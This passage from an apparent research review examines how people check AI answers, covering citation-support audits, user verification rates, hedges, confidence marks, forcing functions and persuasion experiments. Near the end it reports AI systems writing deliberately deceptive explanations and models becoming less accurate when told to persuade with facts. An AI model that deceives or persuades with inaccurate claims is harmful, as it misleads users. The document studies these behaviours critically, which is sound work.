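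AI tools that search the web usually cite many sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four such tools on 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. ChatGPT cited about 15 sources per answer, Copilot and Perplexity about eight each, and Gemini about seven. At one minute per source, checking every source in a typical ChatGPT answer would take about 15 minutes.

### How often do people look?

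Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers in Biswas and Lin's data. Questioning includes asking for a source or writing "Are you sure?", and disputing includes pointing out an error or proposing a different answer.

This figure doesn't measure how often people verify answers, because the logs record neither clicks nor browsing outside the chat. A user who read three articles and then moved on counts as having accepted the answer. But a user who only asks "Are you sure?" counts as scrutinising it, although the reply comes from the same system. The data also exclude answers that users never replied to.

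Users scrutinise answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than help with writing, perhaps because users complain when code doesn't run.

Experiments that record mouse activity measure checking more directly. Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over a citation for about 10% of the answers that had one, and Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for about a quarter of the wrong answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. That instruction should have encouraged checking, but the highest rates, both for ChatGPT, were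 about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them.

People may also check without using the citations. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of the questions wrong. The chatbot linked to its sources, a button next to it opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. On about 55% of the questions, participants visited at least one web page other than a chatbot or an AI summary. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of these pages.

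The 55% is probably higher than the rate in everyday use. The search button invited people to check, and they knew the extension was tracking them. Most people who began the survey gave up when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who remained may have been unusual.

Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who generally trusted chatbots checked much less, and people checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so about half of the answers they checked were already correct.

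### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a right answer. If so, over-reliance should fall when checking gets easier or mistakes have worse consequences, and it isn't a fixed weakness of human thinking. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

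The studies varied the effort and the reward separately:

- When the maze was easy, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. As the maze got harder, explanations began to reduce over-reliance, because checking the AI's answer now took much less work than solving the maze alone.
- Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance more.
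- When people could earn more for a correct answer, they relied less on wrong ones.

In the last study, Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated how much money an explanation was worth to participants. Participants valued an explanation more when it was easy to follow and when the maze was hard.

These results help explain why earlier experiments, in which explanations saved people little work, often found no benefit. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, since anyone who traces a route can see whether it reaches the exit. A user with a list of links has to choose one, find the relevant passage and decide whether it matches the answer.

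The same reasoning implies that people will check less as AI improves. If a tool is right 80% of the time and each check takes a minute, a user who checks every answer finds an error about every five minutes, assuming that checking always reveals errors. At 95% accuracy, the user finds one about every 20 minutes. Skipping most checks may then be reasonable, unless a single missed error could do far more harm than the time saved is worth.

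### Would the cited page reveal the error?

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford University published an early audit of citation support in four AI search engines. Human judges found that about 75% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied, and that citations fully supported only about 52% of sentences.

More recent audits still find the problem. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of between 40% and 80%, depending on the system, among AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report.

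*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write research reports with citations. Software then fetched the cited pages, and a language model judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows four of the models, including those with the best and worst citation support among the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

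| | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who clicked a link for a quick look would nearly always find a real page, usually on the right subject. With most of these models, a user who read the cited pages closely would find that about half of them didn't support the claims they were cited for.

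Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages were less likely to support a claim when they let two models make more searches and other tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so the reports that drew on the most research would have looked just as well sourced as the others.

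The method may make these figures too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every earlier sentence without a citation, though it may not have been meant for all of them. The judging model also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. The 2023 audit used human judges and shorter answers, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show whether citations have become better or worse.

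When a user opens a cited link and doesn't find the claim there, the claim may still be true and the citation misplaced. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traces claims back to everything the tool had found. The citation next to the claim was the most common source of support, at 30% to 46%, but a substantial share of claims had support only from another page cited in the same answer or from a search result that the tool never cited. For ChatGPT, these three groups got similar scores for factual accuracy (3.47, 3.35 and 3.33), while claims with no support in anything the tool had found scored lower.

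This makes checking less useful. In an invented example, a tool makes 1,000 claims, 900 of them right, and a user opens the citation for each claim. The two versions below differ only in how often the cited page supports a right claim. In both, the page appears to support 10% of the wrong claims.

| | Good citations | Poor citations |
|---|---|---|
| Right claims that the page supports | 95% (855 of 900) | 55% (495 of 900) |
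| Right claims that the page doesn't support | 45 | 405 |
| Wrong claims that the page doesn't support | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that an unsupported claim is wrong | 67% | 18% |

A page that doesn't support the claim is a strong warning when citations are generally good, but a weak one when they are generally poor. With poor citations, a user who rejected every unsupported claim would reject 405 right claims to avoid 90 wrong ones. Users who learn this from experience have a good reason to stop opening links. When a page does support the claim, the user can be fairly confident in it whether the citations are generally good or poor, since about 1% or 2% of supported claims are wrong.

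The quality of the source also matters. Ouyang and Narechania collected 1,517 references from nine systems in July 2025 and scored them out of 20 using a librarians' checklist, with criteria such as recency, relevance and authority. ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, at 15.48, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS scored lowest, at 11.65. A source can score well on this checklist without supporting the sentence that cites it.

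### Does searching the web help?

Users who don't trust the citations can look for evidence themselves. *Catch Me if You Search*, by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), provides good evidence that this helps when the web has the answer. The researchers showed each of 560 people three correct answers, three slightly wrong ones and three very wrong ones. For example, one slightly wrong answer was that swallowed chewing gum can often block the intestines. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.

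Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5:

| | Correct answers | Slightly wrong | Very wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

People who searched for themselves rated correct answers higher and wrong answers lower than people who saw only the answers. The gap between their ratings of correct and slightly wrong answers was 0.74 points, compared with 0.32 for people who saw only the answers. Ready-made search results lowered the ratings of wrong answers about as much as searching did, but didn't raise the ratings of correct ones.

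Even after searching, people rated slightly wrong answers 3.42 on average, above the middle of the scale. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, so most of these people could have found the correction. Some may not have noticed the conflict, while others may have decided that an answer with one error was still mostly accurate. The experiment measured ratings, so it can't show how many people would have acted on the wrong information.

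Both groups with search results also rated the AI itself lower overall than the group without them (3.34 and 3.33, compared with 3.55). Adding search results to help users catch errors could therefore make them like a company's product less.

Nahar and colleagues made people look at search results, or at least showed them the results. Yazan and colleagues let participants choose whether to search, and found that those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. This doesn't show that searching is useless, because everyone in the experiment had access to search, and the people who searched a lot may have been those who found the questions hardest.

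Web pages also disagree on the answers to these questions. For every question, the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The answer key said Colombia, and the chatbot said Venezuela. A participant who looked up Wikipedia's list of "megadiverse" countries would have found Venezuela ahead of Colombia, and might reasonably have concluded that the chatbot was right. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, but on these questions a second source could easily repeat the mistake.

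Yazan and colleagues also mention five earlier experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false or misleading news articles. Searching seems to help when most results contain the right answer, as they did for Nahar and colleagues' participants, and can mislead people when they don't.

In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who visited more AI tools, such as a second chatbot, were more accurate. But participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than they usually did, so people who use several AI tools may be better at this kind of task anyway. The data therefore give only weak support for their suggestion to verify answers by consulting another AI.

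The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot, and the other half got a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version significantly more often than with the neutral one (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues stress this result, but the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057). In both cases, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement. A warm tone therefore seems to make people more willing to accept whatever the chatbot tells them, as Feature A did in the invented example. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when they explained how they had decided whom to believe.

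### Do people overrule the AI when they could?

People can check some wrong answers without a source. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which are designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

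In their first study, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could ask a chatbot for help. The chatbot randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People who had the chatbot asked it about half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a difference of only 13 percentage points. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

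The 79.8% overstates how many mistakes the chatbot caused, because people without it got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could use it got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% right when it was set to answer wrongly. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, a rough calculation suggests that people would have been right without it in about a third of the cases where they followed its wrong answer.

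People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Part of this difference was justified, because the chatbot was right about half the time and its users got about 51% of the puzzles right, five points more than people working alone. But their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, and it wasn't significantly lower among those who had received more wrong answers.

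This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people skip checks mainly because checking is hard, since checking the ball's price takes a few seconds. People may not have realised that checking was so easy, or may have had little reason to care, since the first study didn't reward correct answers. In a later study, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

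Users who can't check an answer can still say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, some could ask the AI and the others couldn't. Half of each group gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

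| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

When the AI was available, people almost never said "I don't know", gave fewer right answers and were far more confident. Having money at stake made them ask the AI slightly less often and answer correctly more often, but it didn't significantly increase how often they said "I don't know". In the two later experiments, which reminded people of the payment before every question, money did modestly increase how often they said it. For example, when the AI's answer was shown automatically, the rate rose from 1% to 7%, still far below the 39% among people who had money at stake and no AI.

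Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly relying on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has a reason to prefer its answer to "I don't know", and the experiments don't show what people would do with a tool they knew to be unreliable. The number of right answers also fell, which is harder to justify because it means that some people gave up a correct answer they would have given on their own.

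The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked for the answers elsewhere. A search might not have helped much, because they had deliberately chosen details that people rarely write about online. Participants would have had to watch the film to check some of the answers.

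## Do warnings, confidence marks and prompts to verify reduce misplaced trust?

People rarely check an AI's answers and, when they have an AI to ask, rarely admit that they don't know. Some features meant to make them more careful require almost no effort, such as a line of small print about possible mistakes. Others mark a particular answer as doubtful, show the evidence next to each claim, or hold the answer back until the user has done some thinking. Marks on particular answers have worked best so far, but they help much only when they are well placed. The features that require more effort tend to make people warier, but few experiments show that they make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

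### Notices on every answer

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is the simplest verification prompt. It applies equally to every answer, so it can't help people pick out the wrong ones. It can help only by prompting them to check, and there is little evidence that it does.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard ChatGPT warning did not change how medical students working on diagnoses took the AI's advice, compared with no warning. In another, measures that drew attention to where information came from made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-written misinformation.

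More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment across three subject areas in which people learned where the AI tended to fail. They became better at catching its errors and relied on it more appropriately. This makes sense, because knowing which kinds of cases the system often gets wrong gives people a reason to doubt those answers more than others.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested how to display a disclaimer. In total, 52 people rated short passages of advice about finance, health and AI, some of which had a disclaimer in plain type, in bold or as a banner. They rated the disclaimer's influence on their opinion at 3.23 out of 5 for plain type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not significant. But they also gave an average rating of 3.12 when the passage had no disclaimer, so the ratings can't be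 a good measure of its influence. Todkar also argues that some readers take an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. This is possible, but the evidence is a handful of written comments.

### Doubt in words

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." applies to one answer, so it can in principle distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers with links, presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine but adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. All four groups could search the web.

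One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In two others, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so wrong answers were no more likely to be hedged than right ones. The fourth group worked without the AI, and the table shows how often their answers happened to match the AI's.

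| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
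| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

Overall, people with plain AI answers got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 74.2% for people without the AI. Those with plain answers had largely replaced their own research with the AI. They reported using a web search for about 19% of the questions, compared with about 93% for people without the AI.

The first-person hedges recovered most of that loss, raising accuracy to 72.8%, a significant improvement over plain answers. The impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, which was not significant. People still accepted about half of the wrong answers that came with an explicit statement of doubt.

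Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, which is true of the groups as a whole. But much of the first-person group's advantage came from answers without a hedge. Its members accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in each of the other two AI groups. Seeing the system hedge half the time seems to have made them warier of all its answers, and they were significantly less willing to use it in future.

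On individual answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, cutting overall agreement with the AI from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not statistically significant. These comparisons are rough, because the split between right and wrong answers was exploratory and the estimates come from separate statistical models. Still, a designer who wants users to doubt one answer rather than the whole system shouldn't assume the first-person hedge works better.

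Somewhat surprisingly, random hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, probably because some people responded by looking for evidence, which tended to favour the right answer. In written comments, 11 participants mentioned opening the AI's links when it hedged, and 13 mentioned doing their own searches.

Random hedging would do harm with a more accurate AI. If the system had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted to it in the same way, impersonal hedges would have lowered users' accuracy on hedged answers by about nine points, and first-person hedges by about two.

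### Doubt in colour

Colour can show which part of an answer is doubtful. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust ratings, but they didn't test whether it helped people catch errors. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this with participants who chose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length.

In a first experiment with 90 people, some used an ordinary search engine and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5. On four easy comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On a fifth comparison, the AI tended to give the wrong cargo space for a Toyota 4Runner. There, 93% of the people with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

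In the second experiment, all 120 people used an AI tool, and some saw colours on the measurements in its answers. The colours were based on the probability the model assigned to each number as it wrote it. Numbers with a probability of 50% or below were red, and one version also coloured the rest green.

| | Correct choice when the AI tended to err |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
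| Red only | 53% |

On the two easy tasks, where the AI was mostly right and confident, all three groups did about equally well. On the hard task, people with highlighting improved mainly by asking again. In the two highlighting groups, 31 people began that task with a single question comparing both cars, and 15 of them asked a follow-up. Of the 19 people who began this way without highlighting, at most two asked a follow-up.

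The improvement is large, but the setup was very favourable. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task. Errors therefore tended to appear in red, and anyone who asked again got the right figure, whereas a real chatbot may repeat its mistake. The easy tasks also included few red marks on correct numbers, so there was little chance to see how often such marks lead people to reject a right answer.

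The probability behind the colours is also an imperfect guide to truth. It is the model's estimate of how likely that number was to come next in the text, which can be high for a common misconception. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an experiment with programmers in which highlighting the code most likely to need editing worked better than highlighting the code to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

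### When the mark is wrong

Confidence marks are well calibrated if, for example, about 85% of the answers marked 85% are right. To help readers find errors, the marks also have to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. A tool that is right 90% of the time and marks every answer 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its marks are no more help in finding errors than the same notice on every answer.

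The figures from Kim and colleagues give an idea of how much this matters. If people reacted to each type of answer as they did in the experiment, their discrimination would depend on where the hedges appeared:

| | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on all wrong answers and no right ones | 44 points | 43 points |
| Hedges on all right answers and no wrong ones | 33 points | 16 points |

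People would probably react more strongly to hedges that had proved reliable, so the real difference could be larger.

Warren and colleagues studied confidence marks in all three parts of *When Should I Trust This?*: interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 American AI users, and the experiment in which 5,151 people each judged one chatbot answer. The interviewees understood "confidence" in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

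One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the AI had checked its own answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Even if answers marked 85% were right exactly 85% of the time, the mark would give this person a reason to skip a check that might have caught one of the wrong ones. Another interviewee instead used confidence to decide how much research to do.

Most survey respondents said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice (79%), legal matters (77%) or everyday questions such as recipes (59%). Yet requesting a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often reported searching online or reviewing the AI's sources. About 96% said they checked answers at least some of the time, but click records in other studies show much less checking.

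In the experiment, the answers on gardening, physics and medicine came with no mark, with source icons, or with one of four confidence marks. These marks were a text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), and a confidently or doubtfully worded sentence alongside source icons.

The choice of mark explained only 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in people's ratings of accuracy, trust and overall impression. People trusted answers with text labels or source icons slightly more than answers with percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Neither labels nor icons increased trust significantly compared with no mark.

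Whether the mark was high or low mattered more. People rated answers with a high-confidence mark at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers with a low one at 3.62. Among the same participants, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The mark therefore affected people's judgment about as much as the truth of the answer did. Warren and colleagues found no sign that it worked differently on right and wrong answers, so the two effects can roughly be added together:

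| | High-confidence mark | Low-confidence mark |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Wrong answer | 3.70 | 3.54 |

By this estimate, people judged wrong answers with a confident mark to be as accurate as right answers with a doubtful mark. One of those wrong answers recommended starting a blood-pressure drug at five times the dose given in the right answer. The effects are small, though, and people rated a single screenshot without having to act on it.

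After participants gave their ratings, they learned whether the answer was right, and the type of mark no longer affected their trust. This offers limited reassurance because chatbot users seldom learn in time that an answer is wrong, and once they do, they no longer need a label.

People trusted the medical answers least, whatever confidence mark they carried. Warren and colleagues suggest that the marks may also work less well for medical questions, but in their main test of perceived accuracy, the marks' effect did not differ significantly between topics. The medical answers also ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, which may itself have lowered the ratings.

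Trust fell more after the reveal when people had seen a high-confidence mark than when they had seen a low one. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that tools should lean toward showing low confidence. That would protect a tool's reputation and prevent some over-reliance, but people would also reject more right answers. If a tool leaned too far, it would mark nearly every answer as doubtful, and users would learn as little from the marks as from a standard disclaimer.

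### Evidence beside each claim

To use a confidence mark, people have to trust the tool's own rating of how reliable its answer is. A tool can instead show the evidence next to the claim, so that people can judge whether the evidence supports the claim without opening and searching a page.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for scientists that splits an AI's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims. It then shows which of the answer's claims have support, which have none, and what the answer left out. In a test, 26 people in research roles at NASA each edited two AI-written texts about plans for exploring Mars. They edited one text with the tool and the other with an ordinary interface that showed the source passage when they clicked on part of an answer.

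| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the AI's text (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell significantly, but reliance and confidence didn't change significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people became more cautious but kept the AI's text because revising it was hard work. This explanation is plausible because participants were aiming to finish each text in about 20 minutes with an unfamiliar interface.

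Another possibility is that PaperTrail helped people find errors without changing their reliance score. The score compares the words in the edited text with those in the original, and a score of 1 means no changes. Suppose a draft describes a Mars base for 500 people and the paper describes one for 50. A scientist who corrects the number has fixed a serious error, but would still score above 0.99 because only one word in about 300 has changed. Someone who rewrote every sentence but kept the wrong number would appear far less reliant. It is also possible that PaperTrail didn't help at all. Only a count of the errors people caught and the correct claims they removed could show which is true.

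Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, reported results separately for right and wrong AI advice. Each of 69 doctors, 25 of them radiologists, diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from a list of 14 options. The AI, an image classifier rather than a chatbot, was right on two-thirds of the X-rays. With two-factor retrieval, the system shows the doctor the AI's diagnosis alongside four X-rays that other physicians have confirmed as examples of that condition. The doctor then decides whether the new X-ray resembles them.

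| | Doctors' accuracy when the AI was right | Doctors' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis with heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with example X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The five-point advantage of example X-rays over the diagnosis alone is well within the margin of error, about 12 points for each figure in that column. The paper reports that examples gave the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but that figure covers only cases where the AI was right. Across all cases, accuracy works out at about 55% with examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone.

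Solomon and colleagues also argue that doctors fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because they did no worse with it than without it. But those X-rays were so difficult that doctors working alone got only a quarter of them right, so there were few correct diagnoses that the AI could have changed to wrong ones. With 14 options, a doctor could also reject the AI's diagnosis and choose a different wrong one, so these figures don't show how often doctors accepted its mistakes.

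Another weakness of the example images is that all four show the condition the AI has suggested. A doctor deciding between two diseases that look alike might accept a fair match without seeing that examples of the other disease match better. The factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' experiment had an easier comparison, because a picture of a faultless circuit board helps to reveal any defect.

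Showing more evidence also gives people more to read. To reduce that burden, *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, and suggests what to do about each. In a test with 18 people, users verified answers more efficiently and found the work less demanding than with ordinary confidence cues. In interviews with 12 other people, readers reported difficulty deciding even which part of a text they were unsure about, which suggests why ranking might help.

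### Making people think first

Users are free to ignore all of these features, but not cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision and make the person think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice on nutrition decisions. They tested three versions, in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it.

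These steps reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people in the 2021 experiment often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Answering first should help because it gives people something to compare with the AI's answer. If someone writes 1932 for the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge and the tool then answers 1930, the conflict is obvious. But someone with no idea when the bridge opened can only guess, and has little reason to defend that answer. Knowledge isn't always enough either, since some doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered correctly first and still switched to the AI's wrong answer.

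Later tests of forcing steps have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing steps may have made people defer to AI more.

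Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three milder interventions with language models in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), using LSAT questions and numerical estimation problems. The first was a disclaimer, the second highlighted the words the model was unsure of, and the third gave advice that implied the answer without stating it, so people had to work out the last step.

Warren and colleagues report that highlighting reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject right answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that leaving out the direct answer also reduced over-reliance, but that both methods often took extra time and neither reliably improved appropriate reliance. People accepted fewer of the AI's answers without getting much better at choosing which ones to accept.

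Martin-Boyle and colleagues also cite this experiment as evidence that a simple disclaimer can work if it stays on the screen, but the standard ChatGPT warning failed among medical students. The difference in tasks may explain this, since people who doubt an answer to a logic question can recheck it on the spot, while students who doubt a diagnosis may have no quick way to test it.

A tool could limit the burden on users by interrupting them only when an answer is doubtful, but this depends on how well it detects doubtful answers. Suppose a tool interrupts users on 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If it gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right, users get 170 interruptions, and 47% of them concern a real error. If the tool improves to 980 right answers, users get 114 interruptions, and only 14% concern a real error. Doctors already have a similar problem with medical software,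 which shows so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them. A tool that makes fewer mistakes therefore also has to raise fewer false alarms if its warnings are to remain worth heeding.

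## Do citations and explanations limit manipulation, or serve it?

A confidence mark can warn users only about answers the tool rates as doubtful. A shop that builds a chatbot to sell its products, or a campaign that builds one to win votes, has no reason to flag the claims it wants people to believe. Developers can also push a tool in this direction unintentionally if they reward convincing answers during training.

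Manipulation is influence by means other than good reasons, so explanations and citations limit it only when they let the user check a claim, such as by comparing it with the cited page. An explanation that the user can't check may make manipulation easier.

### Explanations written to mislead

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave its verdict on each headline, and participants could change their rating. Half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3.

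The researchers estimated that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that adding reasons raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, they estimated that a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and that adding reasons lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, reasons increased the lie's effect by more than 40%. The smallest of these effects is less certain than its p-value (0.009) suggests, because the researchers treated each person's 20 ratings as independent.

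The claim in the title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, has weaker support. It rests on how far people moved their ratings. Someone who already believes a true headline can't move much further when an honest explanation confirms it, while a deceptive one has plenty of room to change their mind. (In a parallel test with trivia, one of the paper's own examples has the wrong answer key. It counts "the black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders really are orange.)

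Participants could resist some of the deceptive explanations. When the reasons didn't imply the verdict, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower. For example, one explanation supported a headline about the television channel Newsmax planning to expand. The reasons given were that the channel backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. A reader can see without looking anything up that both facts could be true of a channel with no such plans, but checking the logic this way doesn't expose a valid argument from a false premise.

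In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and business. The AI answered 30 of them wrong, and a language model wrote an explanation for every answer. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and named the main basis for their rating. In about 65% of cases they named the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 and 4.59). When they named what they already knew, they trusted right answers much more than wrong ones (5.76 and 4.47).

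The near-tie therefore covers only the cases where people relied on the explanation, presumably often because they didn't know the subject. In those cases, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Because every answer came with an explanation, the result doesn't show that explanations raised trust in wrong answers. Explanations that resembled sober expert advice tended to earn more trust than flattering or emotional ones, so being wary of flattery or emotional appeals would not have helped much.

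### Persuasion by weight of facts

Much larger experiments have tested AI systems that argue for a political position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

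The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all the combinations of model, training and instruction, and 75% among models that had their developers' own training.

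Most of the claims were accurate. Software that checked 466,769 of them rated 81% as more accurate than inaccurate. But the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate:

| Share of claims rated accurate | Other instructions | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

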